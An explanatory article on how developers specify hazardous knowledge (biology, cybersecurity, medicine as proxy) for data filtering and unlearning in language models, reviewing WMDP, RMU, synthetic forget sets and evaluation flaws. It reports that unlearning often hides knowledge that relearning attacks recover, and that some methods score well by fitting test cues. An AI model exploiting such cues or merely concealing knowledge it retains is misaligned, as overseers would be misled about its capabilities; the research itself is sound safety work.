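# Specifying Hazardous Knowledge by Example or by Description When Removing It from AI Models

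## What it means to tell a training process what to remove

A large language model learns by predicting text, and it picks up whatever its training text contains. For a few subjects, such as biological weapons or attacks on computer systems, developers would prefer that the model lack this knowledge, or at least not pass it on. Techniques for this include data filtering, which takes material out of the training text before the model learns from it, and unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses, or no longer shows, chosen knowledge. With either technique, developers first have to specify what to remove in a form that a training process can use.

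Developers cannot specify hazardous knowledge by listing all of it. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, distinguish requests to forget particular records, which can be listed, from requests to forget a broad domain such as biosecurity, which they call "non-enumerable". They also distinguish two versions of the list a developer would want. The real forget set contains every text in the training corpus that belongs to the domain. The ideal forget set adds restatements and logical consequences of those texts, including ones that appear nowhere in the corpus. Few people outside the company that trained a model can search its corpus, so even the real set is usually unavailable. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, add that a model may assemble a harmful capability from pieces of knowledge that are each harmless, a problem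 that no list would solve. They expect developers to redefine the target over several rounds as new routes to harm are discovered.

Every method therefore uses examples or descriptions as a stand-in for the domain, and these will leave some of its content out. Training removes the omitted content from the model only if the effect of the training spreads to it.

### Four stand-ins for one domain

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to produce language models that know biology but not medicine. They chose medicine as a harmless proxy because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous capabilities. A developer with the same aim could specify "medicine" in four ways.

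The most direct way to tell a training process what to remove is to give it examples, such as a few thousand articles from PubMed, the medical literature database. In one experiment, Rathi and Radford used PubMed articles as the text to forget and Project Gutenberg books as the text to keep. The training process has to infer what the articles have in common, but besides being about medicine, most are recent, technical and laid out as research reports. The process could use any of these features to distinguish them from the older Gutenberg books, and it would then treat biology papers as text to forget too.

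A written description can make some of a topic's boundaries explicit. Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine includes symptoms, diagnoses, treatments, human physiology, virology and medical genetics, but excludes psychiatry, public health, cosmetic surgery, and pregnancy and childcare. A collection of PubMed articles would define medicine differently, since PubMed contains many articles on psychiatry and epidemiology. But an exclusion such as "non-medical biochemistry" helps only a reader who already knows roughly where medicine ends.

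A classifier is a model that scores whether a text belongs to the target. It can score a training corpus too large for any team of people to read. But its boundary is encoded in numerical weights, which nobody can check line by line as they would a definition.

The last option is a rubric, a list of scoring criteria usually written by experts. Rathi and Radford did not use one, but a physician might write one that gives a passage one point for naming a treatment, another for giving a dose, and two more for explaining how to choose between drugs for a particular patient. A page on cell membranes would score zero. Because a rubric measures how strongly a passage belongs to the category, someone still has to choose the cut-off.

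These forms can be converted into one another, and most working systems chain several together. Rathi and Radford prompted Claude Sonnet 4, a general-purpose language model, with their definition and some examples. They derived labels from its yes-or-no answers, trained a much smaller classifier on those labels, and used the classifier to sort the training text. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a chain that starts from a graded scale of safety risk. Language models scored texts on the scale, and about 10,000 annotated examples were used to train a small classifier. A constitution, meaning a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, can be used to prompt a model to write the examples. For WMDP, a public test of knowledge close to hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, experts collected texts by hand. Even a request that names only a person or a topic usually ends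 up as a set of sample texts, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). Each conversion can add errors. If a description covers a topic but the generated examples skip it, the classifier trained on those examples may miss it too.

*Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) has developers specify only what the model should keep, rather than list hazards to remove, because a fixed forget set generalizes poorly to harmful inputs outside it. The method trains the model to forget text that it generates itself. This makes the model much narrower, since anything developers didn't list is also meant to be removed.

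### Not knowing and not telling

Developers can apply a specification of hazardous knowledge at four points. Filtering applies it before training, and unlearning applies it to the finished model. Refusal training uses sample requests paired with refusals to teach the model to decline questions in the target domain. Separate classifiers outside the model block prompts or answers. Refusal training and outside classifiers leave the knowledge in the model. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) similarly distinguish removing the influence of training data from suppressing outputs, and argue that neither can replace the other. The difference matters most for models with public weights, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the outside classifiers and can train it further.

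Unlearning often suppresses knowledge without removing it from the model. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports an attack designed to recover this hidden knowledge. For every method tested, the attack recovered at least 88% of the accuracy that models had before unlearning, provided the knowledge came from the original training and unlearning had left other abilities largely intact.

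Rathi and Radford saw something similar with medicine. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal representation of the forget texts toward a random direction. Initially, the RMU model's prediction loss on medical text was about three times that of the filtered model. But when both were trained further on medical articles, the RMU model improved steeply within a couple of steps, while the filtered model improved gradually. A model that scores badly right after unlearning may therefore still hold most of the knowledge.

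Filtering training data comes closer to making a model truly ignorant, but only of what the filter caught. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw him because he also appeared in people's personal photographs, which the specification did not cover. A user can also supply a missing fact in the prompt, and the model may then reason with it as if it had learned it in training.

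### The forget loss and the retain loss

Most unlearning methods share one objective. In the form that *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) gives, with slightly simplified notation, it reads:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\big[\ell_{\text{forget}}(x;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\big[\ell_{\text{retain}}(x;\theta)\big]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and 𝔼 means an average over the texts in a set. The forget set $D_f$ holds texts that represent what the model should lose, and the retain set $D_r$ holds texts that represent what it should keep. Training adjusts the parameters to minimize the sum of the average forget loss on $D_f$ and the average retain loss on $D_r$, with λ setting the weight of the retain loss.

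The simplest version is gradient ascent with a retain term. Its forget loss is the log-probability that the model assigns to a forget text, so the loss falls as the text becomes less likely. The retain loss is the ordinary training loss, which falls as a retain text becomes more likely. Log-probability has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the forget loss indefinitely. Barez and colleagues note that gradient ascent tends to disrupt unrelated knowledge. Other methods replace the forget loss with one based on RMU's random direction, or with training on a fixed reply such as "I don't know", which makes withholding the answer part of the objective.

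The formula consists of two averages over two sets of texts, with no term for the domain. In the textbook definition, the retain set $D_r$ is everything in the training data outside $D_f$, and the goal is a model that behaves as though it had never seen $D_f$. A medical article that the developer failed to list in $D_f$ is therefore part of $D_r$, and a perfect solution would preserve what the model learned from it.

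In practice, developers rarely have the complete retain set either. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) instead uses a mixture of texts close in subject to the forget set and general text such as Wikipedia articles. An unlisted medical article falls in neither set, so what happens to the model's knowledge of its contents depends on how far changes made for some texts carry over to others. These carryover effects can also damage the model's knowledge of biology.

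Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that the retain set in effect defines the forget set, because it marks where the forgetting should stop. They had models unlearn the Challenger space shuttle disaster. When the word "Challenger" appeared only in the forget texts of the training data, five of six methods left the models unable to identify the first letter that occurs twice in the word.

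### Counting the two errors

A specification can miss some of the target content and also include content outside it. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman to show how hard it is to avoid both errors. If a developer deletes every copyrighted Spiderman picture they can find, pictures of people in Spiderman Halloween costumes remain. Deleting everything to do with spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would probably remove Spiderman, but it would also remove a great deal else.

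Two standard measures track these errors in a filter or classifier. Precision is the share of flagged items that belong to the target. Recall is the share of target items that are flagged. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 documents, of which 50 are medical, and a classifier flags 80 documents, of which 40 are medical.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{40}{80} = 50\% \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{40}{50} = 80\%$$

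The filter has missed 10 medical documents and thrown away 40 harmless ones. A common way to combine the two measures is F1, their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 + 0.8} \approx 0.62$$

Accuracy would be misleading here. The classifier labels 950 of the 1,000 documents correctly, or 95%, but so would a classifier that flagged nothing. Precision also depends on how rare the medical documents are. If only 5 documents in 1,000 were medical, a classifier with the same recall and false alarm rate would catch 4 of them and flag about 42 harmless ones, for a precision of about 9%. Hazardous texts are rare in web data, so even a decent classifier will probably have low precision.

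F1 weights the two errors equally, but a developer worried about weapons may not. Most classifiers give a score, and lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall but lowers precision.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) audited the classifier from *Safety Pretraining*, which rates documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (severe). Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated severe, the audit confirmed 2.7% as severe and found 61% benign, including source code and safety data sheets. Precision depends heavily on how the target is defined. It is 2.7% if only severe documents count as hits, and 39% if documents with any degree of harm count. The audit sampled only documents with scores of 3 or more, so it could not measure how much harmful text the classifier had scored below that. Recall is often harder to measure than precision, which only requires reading what the classifier flagged. Measuring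 recall requires finding harmful documents that the classifier missed, which takes at least part of a list of such documents, and the classifier was needed because no such list existed.

### What a fair test requires

Precision and recall measure how well texts are sorted. To check whether a model has lost its knowledge of the domain, researchers usually ask it questions. The results mean little if the questions come from the same source as the specification. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that several unlearning tests reward methods for fitting the test. One of these tests, TOFU, asks about invented authors, some of whom the model should forget. Thaker and colleagues wrote a filter that searches for the names of the authors to be forgotten and replies with an apology. Without any unlearning, the filter blocked at least 99.7% of the questions about those authors and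 left every correct answer about the others unchanged. They also examined an early version of ECO, a method that trains a classifier to spot WMDP questions. The classifier relied on a line that the testing software adds before each question, in which the word "college" marked the harmless ones. Without that line, its accuracy fell to 37%, which is worse than random guessing.

Peleg and colleagues built a stricter test. One language model wrote the training questions and a different one wrote the test questions. The test also included indirect questions, which never name the topic and were not used in training. The researchers first applied RMU with an older set of training data. Removal looked nearly complete on direct questions, where the model still gave 4% of the target facts. The figure rose to 80% when they added indirect questions, and it was 100% on reversed questions, which give the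 fact and ask for the event.

Even this test covers only new ways of asking about facts that the training had already listed. Showing that removal reaches unlisted content requires questions about other facts in the domain, chosen and written by people who have not seen the specification. The original model must have been able to answer those questions, because otherwise a wrong answer after training is not evidence of removal. Scores on neighbouring subjects must also stay steady, or a model with general damage would pass. A relearning test, which trains the model further on target material, can then help show whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden.

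Few published experiments fully meet this standard. Rathi and Radford report that their filtered models score near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with little loss of performance in other subjects. They say they based their definition of medicine mostly on the topics in their medical tests, including these two. The scores are therefore good evidence that filtering removes what a specification covers, but much weaker evidence that it removes medical knowledge the specification left out.

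## WMDP: experts collect the examples

In *The WMDP Benchmark* (short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) released a widely used corpus of examples of hazardous knowledge, a test of 3,668 multiple-choice questions, and RMU, the unlearning method that Rathi and Radford later compared with filtering. The corpus includes the papers that experts used to write the questions, so it is tied to its test even more closely than Rathi and Radford's definition of medicine was.

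### From a threat model to a collection of papers

Academics and technical consultants began the project by writing a threat model for each of three fields, describing the stages an attacker would go through and where a language model could help. The biology threat model runs from choosing a threat, through repeated rounds of design, construction and testing, to release. The cybersecurity one has four stages, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of a machine after breaking in. The chemistry one runs from obtaining materials to deployment. The experts then chose subfields that matched these stages and wrote questions that an attacker might need to answer in each.

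The biology part has 1,273 questions under six headings: Dual-use Virology, Bioweapons & Bioterrorism, Reverse Genetics & Easy Editing, Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens, Viral Vector Research, and Expanding Access. Cybersecurity has 1,987 questions and chemistry 408. (The first release had 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*.) At least two experts from different organizations checked every question, and the set cost more than $200,000 to develop.

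The threat models also shaped how many questions each subject received. Li and colleagues thought that finding weaknesses in software and writing code to exploit them was often the hardest part of a cyberattack, and that language models might help with it a great deal. They gave this stage 1,242 of the 1,987 cybersecurity questions and information gathering only 20, so a model's cybersecurity score mostly reflects its performance on one stage of the threat model.

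Publishing questions about the most dangerous knowledge would help attackers, so the experts asked about proxy knowledge, meaning its precursors, neighbours and components. They concentrated on offensive knowledge, because a model that had lost defensive knowledge such as biosafety procedures would be less useful to people who protect against attacks. Reviewers removed any question they considered sensitive, and two more experts checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive material. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some areas of dual-use biology cannot appear in a public benchmark. The most hazardous material is therefore unlisted by design, and a developer who uses WMDP as a specification has to hope that removing the listed knowledge also removes this material.

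The questions came with texts for unlearning. The biology forget corpus consists of PubMed papers, including those the question writers used. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which used this corpus to build a filter for training data, reports that it contains 24,453 documents. The matching retain corpus samples general biology papers but excludes the forget papers and any others that match keywords for the question topics.

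The cybersecurity examples relied even more on written descriptions. Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for keywords. They then gave a language model, Mixtral, a list of topics and a written definition of the target, and had it rate each passage from 0 to 10. The definition required enough practical detail to carry out an attack and excluded texts that only discuss the subject. Passages that scored 9 or 10 went into the forget corpus. An unlearning method trains on these passages without access to the definition.

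### How RMU uses the two sets of texts

Each layer of a language model turns every token in a text (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, which later layers take as input. Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) trains the model to produce abnormal activations on forget texts and its usual activations on retain texts.

The procedure starts with two copies of the model, one of which stays frozen. The developer picks a layer and draws a random direction $u$, which stays the same throughout training. On a forget text, the loss measures how far each token's activations at that layer are from a chosen multiple of $u$. On a retain text, it measures how far they are from the activations of the frozen copy. With slightly simplified notation, training minimizes

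$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_f}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_r}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2\Big]$$

Here $h_\theta(t)$ and $h_0(t)$ are the activations for token $t$ in the model being trained and in the frozen copy, respectively, and $|x|$ is the number of tokens in the text. $c$ sets how large the abnormal activations should be, and α sets the weight of the retain loss. Li and colleagues changed weights only in the chosen layer and the two before it. To remove knowledge of both biology and cybersecurity, they alternated between the two forget corpora.

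An earlier version of the method, CUT, used a direction meant to make the model represent hazardous text as a novice would. Further experiments showed that the size of the activations mattered, because later layers struggle to process unusually large ones, but their direction did not. RMU therefore uses a random direction, so all of its information about what to remove comes from the forget and retain texts. The other settings still need care. The value of $c$ was 6.5 for one model and 300 for two others, and Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, describe RMU as sensitive to how the disturbance is designed.

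Li and colleagues built retain corpora for biology and computing, but they used general Wikipedia articles in their main experiments because RMU worked better when the retain texts were clearly different from the forget texts. Similar texts could reteach the model what it was meant to forget. With Wikipedia as the retain set, very little of the training helped the model keep its knowledge of ordinary virology.

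### Results in 2024 and 2026

Li and colleagues applied RMU to three models with public weights. They did not try to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure the benefit would justify the damage to general abilities. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. Every question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B | Yi-34B | Mixtral-8x7B |
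|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 63.7 → 31.2 | 75.3 → 30.7 | 74.8 → 34.0 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0 → 28.2 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 |
| WMDP chemistry (not targeted) | 45.8 → 45.8 | 58.6 → 55.4 | 55.2 → 54.7 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 → 57.1 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 68.2 → 67.1 |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1 → 63.2 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 82.6 → 81.3 |
| MMLU virology | 52.4 → 25.9 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 50.0 → 34.3 |
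| MMLU computer security | 65.0 → 45.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

This was a large improvement on earlier methods. Of three such methods, SCRUB lowered Zephyr's biology score the most, but only to 43.8%, and it also lowered the overall MMLU score to 51.2%.

The overall MMLU score hides most of the harm, because virology and computer security are only two of its 57 subjects. On Zephyr and Yi, accuracy in virology fell to about the level of guessing, although Li and colleagues wanted the models to answer these academic questions. Accuracy on hazardous chemistry barely changed. RMU's effect seems to depend on how close a subject is to the forget texts, not on how dangerous it is. That would help a developer who worries about unlisted content close to the examples, but it would also make the model less useful to a virology student.

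Li and colleagues also checked whether the unlearned models still held hazardous knowledge. Simple classifiers trained to read the right answers from the models' activations did only slightly better than chance. But when they trained an unlearned model further on the cybersecurity forget corpus, its score on the cybersecurity questions recovered. They regard preventing this as outside RMU's purpose, which is to protect models that a company serves through its own systems.

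Researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, present LOCUS, which tries to edit only the parts of a model that matter for the targeted knowledge. It pairs each hazardous question with a harmless one on the same topic, swaps activations between the two, and measures how much each swap changes the model's preference for the correct answer. It then edits the parts with the largest effects. On Qwen3-8B, the average score across all three WMDP fields fell from 62.1% to 38.9%, and the model kept 95.8% of its performance on a set of general tests. Ordinary gradient ascent reached a similar WMDP score but kept only 87.4% of general performance. Further training partly restored the capability when it was strong enough.

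*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports better forgetting on WMDP than existing methods. Its method protects other knowledge differently, by permitting only changes that leave activations on the retain texts almost the same. The paper's mathematics also shows that if the activations on a forget text lie entirely in directions that the retain texts use, no permitted change can affect them. A retain set that includes academic papers close to the hazardous subject may therefore preserve some knowledge of virology, but it also risks protecting some of the hazardous knowledge.

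These figures cannot be used to rank the methods, because Das and Roy use newer models and average over three fields, including chemistry, which Li and colleagues chose not to target.

### A test and a corpus with the same authors

Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge it would need to help an attacker. A high score shows less, since a model might know the facts but be unable to combine them into a plan. For a developer concerned about unlisted content, this argument's weak point is the source of the questions.

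In biology, the same threat model determined the categories, the questions and the choice of papers, and the forget corpus contains the papers the questions were based on. An unlearning method that removed only the facts in those papers would therefore do very well on WMDP. If the experts overlooked a route to a weapon, or left one out because it was too sensitive, neither the corpus nor the test would cover it, and the score would be the same whether or not the model had lost that knowledge.

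RMU probably does more than this worst case. Li and colleagues tried training runs of 150, 300 and 500 batches of text. Covering all 24,453 biology documents in 500 batches would have required about 50 documents per batch. If the batches were smaller, the model was never trained on many of the papers behind the questions, yet it still lost the ability to answer nearly all the questions. The fall in virology scores also shows an effect well beyond the forget texts. It is unknown whether the effect covers the hazardous subjects that the experts left out, because WMDP has no questions about them.

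Li and colleagues ran one test on more dangerous material, using 122 biology questions they had withheld from publication because reviewers found them sensitive. Zephyr scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU. This is useful evidence that removing proxy knowledge can also remove more hazardous knowledge, which is the main assumption behind the benchmark. But the withheld questions came from the same writing process and followed the same threat model as the public ones, and the forget corpus may include their source papers too. They differ from the public questions more in sensitivity than in subject.

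Some newer work brings the specification even closer to the test. Das and Roy's LOCUS uses WMDP questions and their correct answers to find the parts of the model to edit. Das and Roy kept the questions used for editing separate from those used for evaluation. This prevents the method from fitting the test questions, but the two sets still share authors, categories, format and style. A good score on the evaluation questions shows that the edit carries over to similar WMDP questions, but it is weaker evidence about hazardous knowledge than a good score from a method that had never used the benchmark's questions.

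Li and colleagues also released a harmless set of tasks in which the texts and the questions have different authors. The forget texts come from openly licensed textbooks in economics, law or physics, and the questions are the MMLU questions on the same subject. When they used RMU to remove physics, scores on school and college physics fell sharply, while scores on mathematics and MMLU as a whole changed little. This is better evidence that forgetting can spread from a set of texts to questions someone else wrote. But physics textbooks and exams follow much the same curriculum, so the books probably contained most of the tested content.

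*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used the economics version of this task. Its method looks for candidates for removal among a model's own confident errors instead of starting from a forget set. To remove accurate content, it still needs a policy or some record of where the content came from. The reported economics score is 14.2. If that is a percentage of correct answers, it is well below the 25% or so that guessing would give. A model that had simply lost its knowledge of economics should score about 25%. The lower score suggests that the model is either avoiding the right answers, which takes some knowledge of them, or failing to give valid answers.

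### Answering without the knowledge

High scores can also be misleading. O'Brien and colleagues found that choosing the longest answer to every biology question gives a score of 46%. People who write multiple-choice questions often word the correct option more carefully than the wrong ones, which tends to make it longer. This strategy uses no knowledge of biology, yet it would outscore every RMU model in the table.

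A model that had forgotten the biology but could still use cues in the answers could score well above 25%, and a developer might wrongly conclude that unlearning had failed. RMU's scores of 31% to 34% may mean that the models no longer process biology questions normally and cannot use these cues. That would fit RMU's design, which disrupts how the later layers process the whole text. Das and Roy's biology score of 37.8% for Qwen3-8B is harder to interpret, since it could come from remaining knowledge, cues in the answers, or both.

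O'Brien and colleagues made two versions of the biology test that reduce the advantage from guessing. For the first, they showed three other language models the answer options without the questions, and dropped the 405 of 1,273 questions that all three answered correctly. If the models had been guessing at random and independently, all three would have been right on only about 20. The second version has 1,076 questions and measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, corrected for length, so the model cannot compare the options. The questions in both versions still come from the original writers and categories.

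### The case for using it anyway

Before WMDP, companies and government institutes mostly kept their tests of hazardous knowledge private, and many of the tests covered only a few specific scenarios. Outside researchers could not check a company's results or compare their own method with another. WMDP gave them expert-written and reviewed questions that anyone could run. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, an implementation that the UK government hosts, runs each of the three parts on a model with a single command. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge the limits of multiple-choice questions but defend them as standardized and easy to use at scale. The format also suits models not trained for conversation, which might ramble when answering open questions.

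The shared questions let researchers see which methods do clearly worse than others, as in the comparison between RMU and SCRUB. The released corpora also give everyone the same starting point, so someone who replaces the expert papers with texts generated from a domain name can measure how much worse the results get.

Having a second, independent group of experts write questions would fix the problem of shared authorship, but it would be expensive. If the questions were published, developers would start to collect training texts on their topics, and the questions would gradually stop measuring unlisted content. Keeping the questions private would avoid this, as it did for the 122 withheld ones, but other researchers would then have to rely on whoever held them to run the test.

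## Synthetic textbooks: a domain name replaces the expert corpus

Building a corpus the way the WMDP team did takes experts, and each new domain requires different ones. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead had a language model write the forget set from only the domain's name. They ran the same unlearning methods on the generated texts and on the WMDP corpora, which makes this the most direct published comparison between an expert's examples and a bare description.

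### From a name to 20,000 sentences

The generator was GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, prompted to act as a scholar with over 20 years' experience in the domain. It first named ten subdomains of a domain such as biosecurity. For each subdomain, it wrote 20 bullet points for a textbook at each of four levels (elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD), which made 800 points in total. It then wrote five chapters on each point, or 4,000 in all. Zhu and colleagues split the chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest.

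The developer supplies only the domain's name, so the contents of the forget set depend on what the generator associates with it. "Biosecurity" usually means protection against biological threats, whereas the WMDP experts had deliberately concentrated on offensive knowledge. Of the two sample passages that Zhu and colleagues print from the biology textbook, one discusses how to involve indigenous peoples in biosecurity policy, and the other describes health customs around the world, including tea drinking.

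### The rival forget sets

Besides the WMDP corpora, Zhu and colleagues tested two cheap alternatives. For the keyword sets, GPT-4o-mini listed five subdomains and then generated key facts one at a time until there were 20,000. For the filtered sets, a model classified existing documents by whether they belonged to "Biology" or "Computer Science". These fields are much broader than biosecurity and cybersecurity, so a poor result for the filtered sets is weak evidence against filtering with a narrower description.

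They tried every set on two models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with three unlearning methods: RMU, Representation Rerouting (RR) and ELM. RR trains the model until its activations on forget texts no longer resemble the original ones. ELM, explained later in this section, uses the model's own judgement of a named concept. They used general Wikipedia text as the retain set throughout.

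For each combination, the researchers searched over many settings and averaged the three best results. They chose those three partly by accuracy on the WMDP questions, so even the textbook runs relied on the experts' work for tuning. A developer who had only the domain's name would need another way to choose the settings.

### The utility score

Zhu and colleagues combine forgetting and damage in one number:

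$$U = -0.5\,S_f + 0.5\,S_r$$

$S_f$ is the percentage change in accuracy on the target questions. $S_r$ is the average percentage change on three general tests: MMLU, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TriviaQA (trivia). When they used RMU and the expert corpus on Mistral, accuracy on WMDP biology fell from 0.675 to 0.309 and general ability fell by 5.2%:

$$S_f = \frac{0.309 - 0.675}{0.675} = -54.2\% \qquad U = 0.5 \times 54.2 - 0.5 \times 5.2 = 24.5$$

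A model whose accuracy fell to 25%, the level of random guessing, with no general damage would score about 32 in biology. It would score only 20 to 23 in cybersecurity, where both models were less accurate to begin with.

Two models can get similar scores on the single number even when most developers would strongly prefer one over the other. When Zhu and colleagues used RR on Llama 3, the filtered biology set scored 22.9 and the textbook 21.4. The model trained on the filtered set fell to 26.8% accuracy on WMDP but lost 16.6% of its general ability, while the one trained on the textbook fell only to 37.7% but lost 4.1%.

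The published tables also contain errors. In the row worked through above, the accuracies listed for the three general tests imply a loss of about 3.2%, not 5.2%, and other rows have similar mismatches. Differences of two or three points in utility deserve little weight.

### Results in biology

| Model and method | Expert corpus | Textbook | Filtered | Keyword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, RMU | 24.5 | 22.4 | 21.0 | 13.7 |
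| Mistral, RR | 29.4 | 21.5 | 11.1 | 19.2 |
| Mistral, ELM | 18.8 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3, RMU | 28.4 | 15.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3, RR | 26.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 | 2.8 |
| Llama 3, ELM | 7.4 | 12.6 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| Average | 22.4 | 17.8 | 14.5 | 8.7 |

The expert corpus had the highest utility in five of the six rows. The textbook came close with RMU on Mistral, where both sets reduced WMDP accuracy to 30.9%. With RMU on Llama 3, the expert corpus reduced accuracy from 71.0% to 27.8%, but the textbook reduced it only to 49.2% and the keyword set had no effect.

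ELM on Llama 3 is the exception, but the expert corpus result there looks unusually weak, with WMDP accuracy still at 56.7%. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024), which introduced ELM, reports 32.2% using texts from the same corpus on the same model. The textbook probably won more because the settings for the expert corpus were poorly chosen than because the textbook was good.

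Neither set was reliably better at preserving accuracy in neighbouring subjects. With RR on Llama 3, accuracy in college biology stayed at 73.4% after training on the textbook but fell to 57.6% with the expert corpus. On Mistral the order was reversed, with 56.7% for the textbook and 69.7% for the expert corpus.

### Cybersecurity and Harry Potter

In cybersecurity, the textbook's average utility was 17.3 and the WMDP corpus's was 15.0, but one run accounts for the difference. With RR on Mistral, the WMDP corpus reduced accuracy on GSM8K from 50.2% to 3.7%. The WMDP corpus was slightly ahead in four of the other five combinations of method and model. Many of the sets pushed accuracy close to the level of random guessing, which left little room for their scores to differ.

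Zhu and colleagues also tested CTFTime, a corpus of hacking competition write-ups scraped by another team. When they used it with RMU on Mistral, the model lost 37.8% of its general ability, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell to 4.5%. These texts by people who had broken into practice systems did far more damage than the generated ones. Perhaps the write-ups contain so much step-by-step problem solving that the training disrupted this skill too.

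For Harry Potter, excerpts from the novels took the place of the expert corpus. The textbook averaged 28.1 and the novels 15.9. With RMU on Llama 3, training on the novels reduced GSM8K accuracy from 75.3% to 20.6%, while training on the textbook left it at 73.3%. Most sentences in a novel are ordinary English narrative, and a method that pushes a model away from them may well damage its general ability to use English. The size of the gap is doubtful, though, because the table lists a 37.9% loss of general ability for RMU on Mistral with the novels, while the listed accuracies imply about 3%.

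Xu and colleagues found the opposite with a different Harry Potter model and other methods. Only three of those methods left the model with usable performance on the retain set, and for those three, unlearning with the novels preserved more of that performance than unlearning with the textbook.

Having the exact target text does not make removal selective either. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied requests to stop a model from reproducing particular songs and books. They found lines from "Never Gonna Give You Up" in at least 147 documents of one training corpus, and their examples of unexpected sources include a Python file and a sandwich review. They also searched a corpus for text matching 50 requested works and had six models unlearn what they found. The number of passages the models could reproduce fell by 21.4% on average for those works, and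 by 23.4% for works nobody had asked to remove. Unlearning the exact passages used in the test almost eliminated the requested text but also suppressed much of the other works.

### Is the textbook comparable to the expert corpus?

Zhu and colleagues describe their textbooks as comparable to expert-curated data. Xu and colleagues reran the comparison on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and their biology results do not support that description. The table gives percentages of correct answers.

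| Forget set | WMDP biology, RMU | MMLU, RMU | WMDP biology, ELM | MMLU, ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 71.1 | 63.8 | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| Expert corpus | 28.4 | 59.1 | 32.2 | 61.6 |
| Textbook | 33.0 | 45.0 | 60.2 | 60.1 |
| Filtered | 55.8 | 49.4 | 68.8 | 60.6 |
| Keyword | 70.4 | 62.1 | 65.5 | 59.3 |

With RMU, the textbook removed nearly as much knowledge as the expert corpus, but the model lost 29.4% of its MMLU accuracy, compared with 7.3% for the expert corpus. Zhu and colleagues had stopped at a gentler setting, where the textbook did no general damage but left biology accuracy at 49.2%. The two results are consistent, because on this model the textbook gives a worse trade-off between forgetting and damage. With ELM, Xu and colleagues found that the textbook hardly worked, which reverses the one clear advantage Zhu and colleagues had found for it in biology. Xu and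 colleagues were promoting their own generated forget set, so they had a reason to want the textbook to look weak, but no obvious reason to favour the expert corpus.

The word "comparable" is more accurate for cybersecurity. Xu and colleagues' RMU runs ended at 27.2% with the textbook and 26.3% with the expert corpus. With ELM, however, the textbook again did much worse, at 45.3% against 27.1% for the expert corpus.

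The experts' lead in biology may be partly due to their corpus including the papers behind the test questions, which their cybersecurity corpus does not. The textbook has no such link to the questions, so its results are better evidence of how far forgetting can spread. Text that a model wrote from one word reduced Mistral's accuracy from 67.5% to 30.9% on questions written by other people.

The domain name and the expert corpus also seem to specify different subjects. Zhu and colleagues gave pairs of passages to two larger language models and asked which passage was more relevant to the domain. In biosecurity, both models usually chose the textbook passage over the one from the expert corpus. Even if the textbook is more relevant to the word "biosecurity", it may be a worse match for what the developer fears.

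### Does variety explain the results?

Zhu and colleagues expected varied text to work better. They measured variety with Self-BLEU, which scores how much the word sequences in each text recur in the others, so a higher score means more repetitive text. Then they removed the pipeline's steps one by one until the generator wrote chapters from the domain name alone. The utilities are averages over both models and all three methods.

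| Version | Biology Self-BLEU | Biology utility | Cybersecurity Self-BLEU | Cybersecurity utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full pipeline | 0.758 | 17.8 | 0.811 | 17.3 |
| No bullet points | 0.880 | 13.5 | 0.880 | 17.4 |
| No bullet points or audiences | 0.899 | 12.7 | 0.903 | 17.8 |
| Domain name only | 0.930 | 14.2 | 0.930 | 16.9 |

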